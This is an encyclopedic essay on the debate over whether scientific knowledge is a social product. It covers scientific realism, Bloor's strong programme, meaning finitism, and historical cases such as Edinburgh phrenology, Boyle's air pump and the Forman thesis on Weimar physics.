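# Social constructivism and the dispute over whether scientific knowledge is a social product

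## What does it mean to call scientific knowledge a social product?

Social constructivism about science is a family of views on which social processes shape scientific beliefs, the standards for judging them or, in the strongest form, the facts themselves. It is based in the sociology of scientific knowledge (SSK), a field that began in Britain around 1970 and studies both the social causes of scientists' beliefs and the institutions they work in. Its main opponents are scientific realists, who think that science succeeds because its methods track a world that does not depend on us. In 1992 the sociologist Andrew Pickering wrote that for SSK scientific knowledge "had to be understood as a social product". *Sociological Studies and Philosophical Studies* (Ambrogi Alvarez 1996), a history of the field's long quarrel with philosophers, opens with that line. The line can express at least four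 claims, and hardly anyone would deny all of them.

The charge of the electron is a good test case for the claim that scientific knowledge is a social product. Textbooks give the charge as about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, and physicists do not doubt it. One explanation is that the charge exists in nature and the American physicist Robert Millikan found it. Around 1910, he watched tiny charged oil drops drift up and down between two metal plates, worked out the charge on each drop from its speed, and found that the charges were whole multiples of one smallest amount.

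A different answer starts from the fact that physicists today take the electron's charge from teachers and books. Many repeat Millikan's experiment as students, but if they get a different number, their teachers treat it as a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), researchers check only some results by independent repetition and accept many on trust. The philosopher John Hardwig pointed out in 1985 that in a large physics team, no single member may fully understand the evidence for the team's own result.

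Realists have a reply to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, a good chemistry textbook gives its reader good reason to believe in atoms because the scientists behind it had good evidence. The reader gets the belief from other people, but it began with evidence. This reply only moves the question back to whether the evidence settled the matter for Millikan and his colleagues.

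Millikan's oil-drop experiments did not straightforwardly settle whether the electron's charge was the smallest. Felix Ehrenhaft, a physicist in Vienna, ran similar experiments and concluded that there were smaller charges. As Kusch recounts in *Scientific Realism and Social Epistemology*, their dispute became a standard case for sociologists and philosophers. Part of the reason is that the apparatus does not measure charge directly. To calculate a drop's charge from its speed, Millikan needed figures for the viscosity of air and the density of the oil, and a law for the drag on a very small falling sphere. Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions.

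The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem drew the general lesson in 1906. When a hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions together predict an observation that fails to appear, the experimenter can conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, and cannot tell which by logic alone. Even Newton's laws of motion predict nothing observable until someone adds assumptions about which bodies and forces are present.

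Millikan's value for the electron's charge was about 0.6 per cent too low. When X-ray measurements in the late 1920s disagreed with it, physicists eventually traced the error to his figure for the viscosity of air, corrected that figure and kept their belief in the electron. Ehrenhaft's critics also blamed an auxiliary assumption, the density he had assigned to his particles, and rejected his smaller charges. Sociologists of science ask why a community blames one assumption and not another. If the evidence is compatible with more than one theory, which philosophers call underdetermination, something else must settle the choice, and SSK proposes that social factors do. Philosophers dispute how much choice the evidence leaves. In the viscosity case it left little, because other experimenters could measure the viscosity of air without using an oil drop.

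### What scientific realists hold

Psillos (2005), in *Scientific Realism*, divides the realist position into three theses. The metaphysical thesis is that the world has a definite structure that does not depend on minds. The semantic thesis is that scientific theories mean what they appear to mean, so a sentence about electrons describes electrons and is true or false in the same way as a sentence about chairs. The epistemic thesis is that mature theories with a record of successful prediction are well confirmed and approximately true, so the things they describe, or things very like them, exist.

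Psillos uses "mind-independence" to mean that what exists does not depend, logically or conceptually, on anyone's way of finding out about it. This is a stronger claim than that the world contains things other than thoughts. It implies that a theory could meet every standard scientists have and still be false. People who define truth as whatever inquirers would accept under good conditions rule out that possibility, so they are not realists on Psillos's definition, even if they readily talk about electrons.

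A person can also reject realism for reasons unrelated to society. Instrumentalists rejected the semantic thesis, treating theories as tools for prediction. Bas van Fraassen, the best-known living critic of realism, reads theories literally but holds that accepting one requires believing only what it implies about observable things. Realists usually reply with the "no-miracles" argument, that the predictive success of science would be a vast coincidence if its theories were not roughly true. Philosophers still debate this argument. In *Small-r realism* (2026), a draft chapter, the philosopher John Norton sides with the realist intuition and adds that the long-standing problem has been stating it precisely.

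Psillos concedes that science might have failed to track the truth. He regards its success as a contingent fact about the world and about how scientific method has managed to latch onto it. A realist who grants this has good reason to ask which habits and institutions made the success possible, and that is partly a sociological question.

### Four claims in one phrase

In its mildest sense, calling scientific knowledge a "social product" means that social causes help to produce scientific beliefs. Somebody trained Millikan, paid for his laboratory and thought the unit of charge worth years of work. Realists can easily accept this. According to Kusch, the philosopher Tim Lewens has few objections to the demand that all beliefs, including true ones, receive causal explanations. The philosopher David Papineau argues that social influences would make science unreliable only if nothing else shaped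 its conclusions, and he thinks the case studies fall well short of showing this.

A stronger version of the causal claim is less plausible. The philosopher Paul Boghossian states and criticizes it in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his constructivist holds that contact with the evidence can never by itself explain why people believe something, so the explanation must also mention their "contingent needs and interests". The opposing view is only that evidence alone can explain a belief under the right circumstances, so one clear case would be enough to refute the constructivist. Training is also a social cause of belief, but it is not an interest. People need years of instruction to see much in Millikan's apparatus, and that is no reason to distrust what they see once they are trained.

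The phrase can also mean that scientific communities set their own standards of justification. This is plainly true as a description. Particle physicists announce a discovery only when chance alone would produce so strong a signal about once in three and a half million tries, while many psychologists have accepted once in twenty. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that a stricter standard reduces false alarms but leads to more missed discoveries, and that researchers choose between standards by judging which mistake would be worse. A community's values therefore affect its standards. A realist can accept this, since a strict threshold and a lax one can each have a known error rate.

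Most realists reject the further step to epistemic relativism, the view that whether a belief is justified depends on a community's standards, none of which is correct for everyone. Boghossian's main example is the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine over the motion of the Earth. On the view he attributes to the philosopher Richard Rorty, the two men used different systems for deciding what counts as evidence, and no fact makes either system the right one. Epistemic relativism is hard to reconcile with realism's epistemic thesis that our best theories are well confirmed. If confirmation is always relative to a community's standards, the thesis means only that these theories meet our own.

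An even more radical claim is that communities make the facts themselves. Boghossian grants that they make some facts, since there would be no money, priests or presidents if people did not think and talk in certain ways. The dispute is over whether facts about electrons are also made this way. Part of what textbooks say about the electron's charge is a matter of agreement. Since 2019 the International System of Units has defined the charge as exactly 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. A committee settled that number by redefining the coulomb, but it could not have decided that electrons carry unequal charges.

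Boghossian accuses Rorty of confusing two claims. People's choice of a scheme of description may well depend on their needs, but it does not follow that the truth of what they say within that scheme also depends on those needs. It is easy to make a similar mistake with the word "constructed", which writers apply to ideas and theories, to facts in general, and to human traits, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction*. For example, a history of how physicists constructed the concept of the electron does not show that electrons themselves are constructed.

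Realists have to reject the claim that communities make all facts, because it contradicts their metaphysical thesis. Psillos told the philosopher Richard Marshall in an interview that he rejects the claim because the world resists attempts to construct it, and that this resistance is enough to show that the world is independent. A constructivist will answer that social arrangements, such as currencies, also resist people's attempts to change them. Resistance shows only that a thing does not bend to one person's wishes, not that it is independent of everyone's thought and practice.

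The remaining claim is that science could have succeeded with different content. The philosopher Ian Hacking counts this among the points on which constructivists and their critics really disagree. He asked whether any successful investigation of the same subject would have to reach roughly the same results. Kinzel's *State of the field* surveys the answers. Hacking's main example of a "no" is Pickering's history of particle physics, *Constructing Quarks* (1984), according to which physics could have been equally successful without quarks. The physicist Steven Weinberg represents the "yes" side, since he thought that physics research would reach the same final theory from any cultural starting point, given enough money and time.

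Weaker positions lie between these. The historian Peter Bowler argues that without Darwin's *Origin of Species* nineteenth-century biology would have lacked a theory of natural selection, but he does not say that this other biology would have been as successful as ours. His claim is compatible with realism. The strong version, on which the alternative is equally successful and incompatible with actual science, is harder to reconcile with realism. If two incompatible theories could succeed equally, at least one of them would succeed without being true, and the no-miracles argument would lose much of its force.

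Even so, realism does not entail that science had to turn out as it did. Sankey (2007), in *Scientific Realism and the Inevitability of Science*, finds that realism alone has no evident implications either way, and that it has some only when combined with a reliabilist theory of method, roughly the view that scientific methods are justified because they tend to lead to truth. That seems right. A world with a definite structure might never have had any physicists, but if it has physicists whose methods are good at finding that structure, it is hard to see how they could keep finding something else indefinitely.

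### How the content of science became a subject for sociology

Sociologists did not always think scientific knowledge was theirs to explain. Karl Mannheim, who did most to found the sociology of knowledge, argued in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929) that a thinker's social position shapes political and historical thought, but he exempted mathematics and the natural sciences. He observed that the statement "two times two is four" gives no clue to who first made it, or where or when.

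The American sociologist Robert Merton studied the values that govern scientists' conduct, which he separated from the methods of science and its stock of knowledge. His 1942 essay *The Normative Structure of Science* describes four norms: scientists should judge claims without regard to who makes them, share their findings, put personal gain aside and subject everything to organised doubt. Merton wrote that the findings of science "are a product of social collaboration" (quoted in Hillmert 2021, *Normative Structure of Social Science*), by which he meant that they belong to everyone. He thought that the truth of a finding should be judged by "preestablished impersonal criteria", and that sociology had nothing to add to that judgment.

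Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, upset this division of labour with *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists ordinarily work within a paradigm, a shared achievement from which a community learns which problems matter and what a good solution looks like. When one paradigm replaces another, the standards change along with the theory, so no neutral set of rules determines the choice. If he is right, historians cannot explain why a community came to hold its theories without studying the community. Kuhn did not take the idea much further, but a younger generation did, and they soon split into schools.

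David Bloor and Barry Barnes in Edinburgh sought general causal explanations of scientific belief, an approach they called the strong programme. Harry Collins in Bath followed ongoing controversies to see how scientists settle disputes that experiments have not resolved. Bruno Latour and his colleagues in Paris went into laboratories to study how scientists produce facts, and later turned against the sociology of scientific knowledge (SSK) for keeping the old division between nature and society.

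Ambrogi Alvarez explains that Bloor chose the word "strong" to mark a contrast with the "weak" approach, in which social causes only distort, so a sociologist has something to explain only when scientists go wrong. Bloor wanted sociologists to explain true beliefs as well, and he laid down four tenets for doing so (causality, impartiality, symmetry and reflexivity). Many readers have misunderstood the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the new sociologists as arguing that social factors determined scientific judgement, and critics have often taken the Edinburgh school to mean that reality plays no part in shaping belief, which Bloor denied.

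## How does the strong programme explain scientific beliefs?

The strong programme began in the Science Studies Unit, a small teaching department at the University of Edinburgh. The biologist C. H. Waddington had persuaded the university to create it in the 1960s to broaden the education of its science students. David Edge, a former radio astronomer, ran it. The first three lecturers, all about twenty-four, had to invent the courses. Barry Barnes had been a research chemist, the historian Steven Shapin had worked in genetics, and David Bloor had studied mathematics, philosophy and experimental psychology. Bloor told François Briatte, in *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), that their scientific training led them to look for the causes of beliefs, whereas people trained in the humanities might have looked for meanings.

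Bloor set out the programme in 1976 in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (second edition 1991). There he attacked the idea behind the "weak" approach, that knowledge is autonomous and grows by its own logic unless something interferes. In the eighteenth century, for example, Antoine Lavoisier explained burning by oxygen, while Joseph Priestley kept to the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. A historian who thinks knowledge is autonomous will say that Lavoisier followed the evidence, and will then look to Priestley's temperament, religion or friendships to explain his stubbornness. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan defended the rule behind this practice, that sociologists should step in only where the rational merits of a belief fail to explain why people hold it.

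Bloor replied that other sciences explain success and failure with the same theory. Physiologists do this for healthy and diseased organisms, and engineers for bridges that stand and bridges that fall. The comparison is fair, but it does not show that the causes are the same in both cases. An engineer who explains both bridges by loads and materials may still find that only one had a cracked beam. Similarly, a historian could explain Lavoisier's and Priestley's beliefs with one theory and find that bias affected only one of them.

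### The four tenets

Bloor summed up his approach in four rules, which Kusch quotes in full.

1. Causality. Historians should look for the conditions that bring a belief about. Bloor adds that social causes will work together with causes of other types, so a historian of chemistry may cite Lavoisier's balance as well as his teachers.
2. Impartiality. True and false beliefs both need explaining, and so do rational and irrational ones, and successes and failures. A historian therefore has to ask why Lavoisier believed in oxygen, even though he was right.
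3. Symmetry. The same types of cause should explain true and false beliefs. If a historian examines Priestley's loyalties, Lavoisier's loyalties need examining too, and if Lavoisier's experiments are part of the story, so is what Priestley made of his own.
4. Reflexivity. The same patterns of explanation must apply to sociology. A sociologist who traces chemists' beliefs to their interests must let others do the same to sociologists, which some critics think is fatal to the programme.

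Impartiality and symmetry are easy to confuse. A historian who attributes Lavoisier's belief to good reasoning and Priestley's to prejudice is impartial in explaining both beliefs, but breaks the symmetry rule by using a different type of cause for each.

Harry Collins illustrates symmetry with a religious example. Many people in the North of Ireland believe that the bread and wine of Communion only represent the body and blood of Christ, while many in the South believe that they become his body and blood. Collins explains the difference by the believers' histories, without reference to the bread itself. This is an easy case, because both groups have the same bread and neither can run a test that would change the other's mind. Chemists can run tests, so to extend the method to them, Bloor had to explain how social convention influences the way they interpret the results. He found an explanation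 in a theory of classification.

### How people learn to classify

In 1903 the French sociologists Émile Durkheim and Marcel Mauss proposed that societies sort things in nature into groups patterned on their own social groups. Critics attacked the idea on empirical, theoretical and logical grounds, and Bloor set out to defend it in *Durkheim and Mauss Revisited* (1982). He used a model of knowledge as a network, which he took from Mary Hesse, the philosopher of science who had taught him at Cambridge.

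The model starts with a child learning a word. An adult points at some birds on a pond and says "duck". These birds are the child's exemplars, or standard examples, and the child then calls other birds ducks when they look similar enough. Bloor points out that the child ignores detectable differences each time, since no two ducks are quite alike. He thinks scientists do the same, and the only difference is that they are more aware of what they are ignoring. A physicist who treats gas molecules as tiny billiard balls knows that they have no colour and don't click when they collide.

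Similarity alone usually doesn't settle how to apply a word. A child learning the word "duck" will eventually call a goose a duck, and an adult will correct the mistake. The child has not misperceived the goose, which does look like a duck, but has yet to learn where English speakers happen to draw the line between the two. According to Kusch, Bloor puts great weight on this point because it shows that even the simplest act of naming involves both a psychological factor, our built-in sense of what resembles what, and a sociological one, the power of other speakers to overrule that sense.

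People then link the things they have classified through simple laws, such as "fire is hot". A law of this kind is an expectation that one thing will probably come with another. People learn most of these laws from authorities and test few of them. The laws are useful because they let people apply a classification with confidence to cases they have never examined, and they can be useful without being true. Kusch's summary gives the example of the steam engine, which relied at first on the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Every law is also connected to others. What we know about mammals, for example, is a set of connected laws about milk, warm blood and breathing, and about how mammals differ from fish.

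Whales do not fit easily into this network because they spend their whole lives in the sea, like fish, but suckle their young, like mammals. Their appearance does not settle which they are. People can call whales fish if they give up the law that no fish gives milk, or mammals if they give up the law that mammals need land. Which law they give up depends partly on what else they want to keep. In 1818 a New York jury heard a naturalist testify that whales are not fish, but still decided that whale oil was fish oil under a law on inspection fees.

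A realist will object that biologists have since settled whether whales are fish by discovering that whales descend from mammals that lived on land, a fact that no convention could have changed. But ancestry alone does not determine how animals are classified. A trout is more closely related to a whale than to a shark, so a biologist who sorts strictly by descent cannot have a group that contains trout and sharks but leaves out whales. Biologists could either count all mammals as fish or stop treating fish as a natural group, and they have mostly done the second. The shape of the family tree does not depend on anyone's decision, but people do decide which branches to name and whether to base names on descent at all. Bloor's model describes these decisions well, but it is less useful for explaining how biologists found out the shape of the tree.

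Any law in the network can be revised, but some hardly ever change. Experience is part of the reason, because a network that kept leading people astray would not last. Hesse called this requirement the "correspondence postulate". Bloor renamed it the "adaptation postulate", because he thought "correspondence" suggested that knowledge could mirror reality perfectly. The rest of the reason is that people protect the parts they care about and revise other parts instead. They tend to protect favourite models and analogies, and boundaries such as the one between mind and matter. They justify this by saying that the protected parts are true or self-evident, but Bloor looks for the cause in their other beliefs and interests. He follows the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who argued that people build their picture of nature partly to control one another, since calling a social arrangement natural is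 a strong way to defend it.

People also protect laws for reasons that have little to do with social control. In the 1920s physicists found that some energy seemed to vanish when certain atomic nuclei decayed. Niels Bohr was willing to give up the conservation of energy, but Wolfgang Pauli kept it, and in 1930 he proposed that an unseen particle carried away the missing energy. Physicists detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956. Pauli was protecting part of the network as Bloor describes, and his belief in conservation had causes. But the most obvious cause is that the law had held everywhere else, and no social arrangement depended on it. Bloor's model can accommodate this case because he allows beliefs as well as interests to explain what people protect, but Douglas's idea then plays no part in the explanation.

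### Meaning finitism and the two vectors

The network model leads to a more general view called meaning finitism, which holds that past uses of a term never fix its next use, so each new application is a judgement by a community. Kochan's *Finitude, Humility, and the Bloor-Latour Debate* reports that Bloor has called it "probably the most important single idea" in the sociological picture of knowledge. Barnes, who did most to develop it, describes every application of a concept as "open-ended and revisable". Bloor told Briatte that finitism is consistent with the 1976 book, which already hinted at it in its discussion of John Stuart Mill.

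The platypus shows why someone might believe this. It has fur and produces milk, but it lays eggs. European naturalists had used the word "mammal" for years before they established that it laid eggs, and all the animals they had called mammals bore live young. Their past use of the word did not settle whether live birth was part of what "mammal" meant or only a trait that mammals had happened to share. A written definition would have been of limited help, because its words would also have had to be applied to new cases. Someone would have had to decide whether the platypus, which has no nipples and oozes milk through its skin, "suckles" its young.

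If, as finitism holds, the community's judgement is all there is to correct usage, it is hard to see how a whole community could misapply one of its own words. Finitists can say that a later community may revise the judgement, but that describes a change of standard, and the people making the change usually think they are correcting an error. Finitism might also seem to imply that society makes the ducks when it decides what counts as a duck. Kochan, who defends the Edinburgh school, admits that its writings on finitism are ambiguous on this point. He answers that a community constructs only the categories by which its members make sense of things, and that the things exist independently. Naturalists, for example, had to decide what to call the platypus, but it laid eggs whatever they decided. On Kochan's reading, finitism is a claim about words and concepts, and a realist can accept a good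 deal of it.

Bloor compares belief to the resultant, or combined effect, of two forces, as when two ropes pull a boat in different directions and it moves along a line between them. One force is experience, and the other is social convention and interests. Two chemists with the same experience but different training can therefore end up with different beliefs, and so can two chemists with the same training but different experience. Bloor thinks the social force is never absent, but he does not say how strong it is. His comparison would also fit a science in which beliefs depend almost entirely on experience.

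### Phrenology in Edinburgh

The best-known application of the method concerns phrenology, a theory of the brain that the physician Franz Josef Gall and his collaborator Caspar Spurzheim developed around 1800. Phrenologists held that the mind consists of some 27 to 35 inborn faculties, such as "amativeness" (sexual love) and a sense of tune, each with its own organ in the brain. They believed that stronger faculties had larger organs and that the skull followed the shape of the brain, so they claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the head. They also allowed that a person's surroundings could encourage or hold back an organ's growth.

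Phrenology became popular in Edinburgh. Its leading promoter in Britain was George Combe, the subject of Davie's *The Greatest Discovery Ever Communicated to Mankind* (2015). The city's Phrenological Society, founded in 1820, eventually had more than 600 members, about 100 of them from the medical profession, according to *The Museums of the Edinburgh Phrenological Society* (2002). In *Phrenological knowledge and the social structure of early nineteenth-century Edinburgh* (1975) and the essay *Homo Phrenologicus* (1979), Shapin, Bloor's colleague at the Science Studies Unit, set out to explain why phrenology won followers there and why others opposed it.

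In the 1979 essay, which Kusch summarises, Shapin borrows from anthropologists three interests that lead people in preliterate societies to gather knowledge of nature: predicting and controlling natural events, managing the social order, and making sense of their own lives. He argues that the same interests sustained phrenology.

Phrenologists were clearly interested in prediction and control. They studied the folds of the brain in great detail, were the first to recognise that grey and white matter have different functions, and noticed that most of the brain consists of fibres. The other two interests came from the social position of the people who took up the theory, mainly members of the middle and lower middle classes, which were rising as commerce and industry weakened the old aristocracy. Phrenology suited them partly because its thirty or so mental faculties, compared with the six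 of traditional philosophy, offered a natural argument for many different occupations and a finer division of labour. Phrenologists also listed a faculty of "conscientiousness", which let people compare their standing with that of others, making competition look like part of human nature.

The boundary between mind and body mattered most. Older philosophy drew it sharply, and people commonly used "spirit" as a metaphor for the governing elite and "hand" for workers. By treating the brain as the mind's organ, though not as the mind itself, phrenologists weakened the boundary and made the old hierarchy look less natural. In terms of the network model, defenders of the old order were protecting a boundary that the phrenologists had good social reasons to redraw.

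Kusch checks Shapin's study of phrenology against the first three of Bloor's tenets. Shapin offers a cause for the middle-class preference for phrenology but does not say it was the only one, so the phrenologists' own observations of the brain can also count as a cause. He does not sort either side's claims into true and false, and he explains the parts of phrenology we now accept by the same types of cause as the parts we reject.

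Shapin's account of phrenology is weaker support for symmetry than it looks, because phrenology was mostly wrong, and someone who thinks that only errors need a social explanation could accept the account. What the phrenologists got right is a harder test. A wish for a finer division of labour could explain why people welcomed thirty faculties, but it does little to explain Gall and Spurzheim's discovery, made by dissecting brains, that the brain is mostly fibre. Social interests may help to explain why these men had an audience and why anyone paid attention to the brain. But an interest in how brains work, together with what they saw in dissection, seems enough to explain the anatomy itself.

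### Two misreadings

Bloor rejects the common reading of the strong programme that only social causes count. He described it to Briatte as the view that scientists "are not influenced by the world or by evidence", and called it completely indefensible. The wording of the causality tenet supports him. He thinks the confusion comes from treating all sociologists of science as one school. Collins did write that sociologists should treat the natural world "as though it did not affect our perception of it", as quoted by Iseda in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*. But this is a rule about how to do sociology, and a person can follow it while believing that the world does affect perception.

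Under the symmetry principle, the same types of cause explain true and false beliefs, but people often mistakenly think the causes must be identical. Tim Lewens, whose argument Kusch reports, illustrates this with the Ames room, a lopsided room built to look normal from one viewing point. One person looks into an ordinary room and another into an Ames room, and both believe they are seeing an ordinary room. Only the first is right. Their eyes and brains worked in the same way, so a neurologist would explain both beliefs with the same theory. But a full explanation would also include the fact that they were looking at different rooms.

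Some critics also read the symmetry principle as a claim that all beliefs are equally valid, and Boghossian attributes that view to the programme. Bloor answers that he asked for equal curiosity about true and false beliefs. He adds that the principle would make no sense unless some beliefs were true and others false.

Bloor's critics have some excuse if they attribute stronger claims to him than he later defended. *The social construction of social constructionism*, a hostile review of the second edition, argues that his theses in 1991 are much weaker than those of the original manifesto, and that he altered the text in places without saying so. Bloor told Briatte that the programme had not changed since 1976. Whoever is right, the later version is the one worth arguing with, because it is more plausible. It is also less surprising, since most historians of science can agree that evidence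 and social conditions both cause beliefs. The disagreement is then about how much each explains in a given case.

### Are interests real causes?

The most serious objection to the phrenology study came from the historian Geoffrey Cantor, who replied to Shapin in the same volume of the journal. In the abstract of *A critique of Shapin's social interpretation of the Edinburgh phrenology debate* (1975), Cantor accepts many of Shapin's historical points but rejects his claim to have explained the debate in social terms. Many critics worry that interests are vague and that sociologists infer them after the fact. Bloor's image of the two ropes shows how this can happen. Sociologists who know what someone believed, and who think the evidence did not settle the matter, can supply whatever interest would make up the difference, since almost any belief suits somebody's interests in some way.

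The philosopher Sir William Hamilton's attack on phrenology can be explained in several ways. According to *Hamilton on Phrenology*, an introduction to his writings on the subject, he argued in papers to the Royal Society of Edinburgh in 1825 and 1826 that phrenology was not a science, and a Tory magazine reported that he had shown it led to fatalism, materialism and atheism. A sociologist could read the attack as a defence of the old social hierarchy. What Hamilton said would fit equally well with a wish to protect religion, or with his simply thinking the theory was bad. The phrenologists are also hard to classify politically. The historian John van Wyhe has argued that many of them did not use the theory to call for social reform, and that some used it for conservative causes.

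The fate of the Phrenological Society raises a similar difficulty. Its membership fell rapidly in the second half of the nineteenth century, and its museum became a financial burden. Edinburgh's middle class did not shrink in those years, so if its interests explain the rise of phrenology, something else has to explain the fall. A defender of Shapin could say that the middle class no longer needed the doctrine once it had won its place. That may be true, but such explanations are too easy to invent. The theory may instead have failed too many tests, in which case experience ultimately explains its decline.

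Iseda reports a different objection from the sociologist Stephen Cole. Cole says that sociologists have shown social influences on what scientists do from day to day, but have not linked them to the specific content of a scientific idea, such as *E* = *mc*². Shapin comes closer than most, because he ties particular features of phrenology to particular features of Edinburgh society. But the link is loose, since a theory with fifteen or sixty faculties would have supported the argument for a division of labour just as well.

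Defenders of the programme answer that historians, juries and neighbours explain people's conduct by their interests every day, and can be right or wrong about it. The sociologists use the word in much the same sense, except that they attach no blame to it and count the wish to predict nature as an interest too. Saying that interests helped cause a belief therefore does not accuse the believer of bias. Shapin has little patience with the debate about whether such explanations are possible. He writes in *History of Science and its Sociological Reconstructions* that one can debate the possibility of a historical sociology of scientific knowledge "or one can do it".

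The reply answers the objection that explanations by interest are illegitimate in principle, but any particular explanation still needs the same support as other causal claims. Kusch observes that the Edinburgh sociologists treat classes and interests as real things with real effects, much as physicists treat electrons. He also notes that they do not think their theories predict much, beyond the general expectation that social factors will turn up in all scientific knowledge. Appeals to interests therefore cannot be justified by successful predictions, as appeals to electrons were, and the evidence has to come from the historical record. In the case of phrenology, letters in which members of the Society say what they liked about the theory would help. Knowing the occupations of people who went to the same lectures and were not convinced would help even more.

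## Do historical case studies show social interests shaping science?

Because phrenology failed, a critic can accept that social interests sustained it and still think that good science doesn't depend on them. Sociologists and historians have therefore looked for social causes behind science that lasted. Three standard examples are Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's study of Robert Boyle's experiments on air pressure, Paul Forman's study of the physicists who gave up strict causality in the 1920s, and Donald MacKenzie's study of a quarrel between statisticians over how to measure association.

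### Boyle's air-pump

In 1659 Boyle, a rich Anglo-Irish natural philosopher, acquired a machine that pumped the air out of a large glass globe. He put a barometer inside, and as his assistants worked the pump, the mercury in the tube fell almost to the level of the mercury in the dish below. Boyle concluded that air pressure had been holding the mercury up. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes disputed this in 1661, arguing that the pump leaked and that a fine fluid always filled the globe.

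In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), Shapin and Schaffer asked how Boyle's results became facts for people who had never seen an air pump. Only a handful of pumps existed in Europe in the 1660s, and they found that nobody built a working one from Boyle's written description alone, so Boyle needed people to take his word. He performed experiments in front of gentlemen and named them in print as witnesses. His reports were long, with detailed engravings and accounts of failures, so that readers could feel they had been in the room, which Shapin and Schaffer call "virtual witnessing". He also urged his colleagues to agree on "matters of fact" and stay tentative about causes, and he declined to say whether the pump's glass globe held a true vacuum.

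Hobbes objected to Boyle's method as much as to his pump. He thought that real knowledge came from demonstration, as in geometry, and that no number of witnesses could replace it. The Royal Society, the experimenters' new club in London, also chose whom to admit, so the witnesses were not the general public. Shapin and Schaffer trace the quarrel to politics. The monarchy had returned in 1660 after a civil war, and Hobbes and Boyle both wanted to prevent another. Hobbes believed that peace required a single authority, so he saw danger in a private society that certified its own facts. Boyle's circle thought people could disagree without fighting if they kept to agreed rules. The book ends with the words "Hobbes was right", meaning that people make their knowledge as they make their states.

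Boyle explained his rules of reporting himself, so the evidence for them is good. The evidence linking them to politics is weaker. The historian Noel Malcolm has argued that the Royal Society kept Hobbes out because his reputation for atheism embarrassed members whose own views were uncomfortably close to his. The historian Barbara Shapiro traces the "matter of fact" to the English law courts, where juries had weighed testimony long before Boyle was born. If she is right, Boyle's practice still had a social origin, but the politics of the 1660s did not create it.

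The Accademia del Cimento in Florence, which a Medici prince ran from 1657 to 1667, also experimented on air pressure. It published its results in a collective voice that named none of the experimenters, as suited a court. So the rules for reporting varied with the political setting, as Shapin and Schaffer would expect, but the mercury stood at about the same height in Florence as in England.

Shapin and Schaffer do not explain Boyle's victory by saying that he was right about the air. Gal (2002), in *Constructivism for Philosophers (Be it a Remark on Realism)*, defends this restraint. If a historian says that physicists accepted relativity because it was true, he argues, her own reason for thinking it true is that Einstein persuaded his colleagues, which is what she set out to explain. The argument is a good warning against lazy history, but later evidence can remove the circularity. A historian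 today believes in air pressure because of altimeters and weather maps, and would do so even if nobody had trusted Boyle's witnesses. She can therefore cite air pressure to explain why the mercury fell, though she still has to explain why people believed the reports.

According to Queijo Olano's *The Symmetrical Leviathan* (2025), Shapin and Schaffer wrote in 2011 that they had meant *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* as both a case study and an agenda for studying knowledge in general. Other cases are needed to show how far that agenda applies.

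### Causality in Weimar Germany

Before the First World War, nearly all physicists assumed that the present state of a system fixes its future, which they called the principle of causality. Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms that physicists worked out in 1925 and 1926, gives only probabilities, such as the chance that a radium atom will break down within a year, but not the day when it will. The usual explanation is that the behavior of atoms forced physicists to give up causality.

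Forman (1971), in *Weimar Culture, Causality, and Quantum Theory, 1918–1927*, pointed out that some physicists and mathematicians gave up causality before they had a theory that required it. The Viennese physicist Franz Exner and the mathematician Hermann Weyl turned against causality soon after the First World War. Richard von Mises, Walter Schottky and Walther Nernst followed in 1921, and Erwin Schrödinger a little later.

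Forman attributed German physicists' turn against causality to the mood of the Weimar Republic, the German state that followed the defeat of 1918. Educated Germans had lost their savings and much of their faith in progress. Many admired Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West* and used "causality" as a term of abuse for everything cold and mechanical. German professors regularly gave public lectures explaining their subjects to colleagues from other faculties, and Forman found physicists making concessions to this mood in them. He concluded that the movement against causality was "primarily an effort by German physicists to adapt the content of their science". In *Revisiting the Forman Thesis* (2022), the historian Alexei Kojevnikov also cites a letter that the physicist Paul Ehrenfest sent to Niels Bohr from the Netherlands just after the war. Ehrenfest described an "uncannily intensive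 reaction against rationalism" and predicted that students would soon prefer warmer and less clear teachers.

John Hendry, who published the best-known reply to Forman in 1980, granted that physicists knew about this hostility and that it influenced their attitudes. But he denied that they had widely rejected causality, and he argued that Forman had overlooked strong reasons within physics for doubting it. Radioactive decay had seemed random since the early 1900s, and Einstein's 1916 account of how atoms emit light gave only the probability of each emission. P. Kraft and P. Kroes objected in 1984 that physicists did not routinely connect quanta with the failure of causality until after 1927, and that Forman had therefore read a later idea back into the early 1920s.

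Exner's 1908 argument that the laws of nature might be statistical is awkward for Forman, because Vienna was still an imperial capital at the time. Forman takes the challenge seriously. The first rival thesis based on wide research appeared after thirty years, according to *An Empirico-Critical Examination of “Vienna Indeterminism”*, the description of his 2021 and 2022 fellowship at CHSTM, a consortium for the history of science.

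Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli changed their minds about causality in opposite directions, which is hard to explain by the public mood. In 1924 Bohr and two colleagues proposed that energy stays constant only on average, and may change in single atomic events. Schrödinger, who had already spoken against causality, was delighted. Pauli was appalled, and after experiments refuted the proposal he wrote that probability had no place in the fundamental laws of physics. By the end of 1926 they had swapped sides. Schrödinger had invented a version of quantum mechanics based on waves that change in a strictly determined way, and Pauli had shown that those waves give the probability of finding an electron at a given place. Each man's own physics had changed in those two years, while German culture hardly had. Kojevnikov thinks that the culture was rich enough to let physicists choose among its values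 as their research required. That is plausible, but it means that the culture explains much less about their views.

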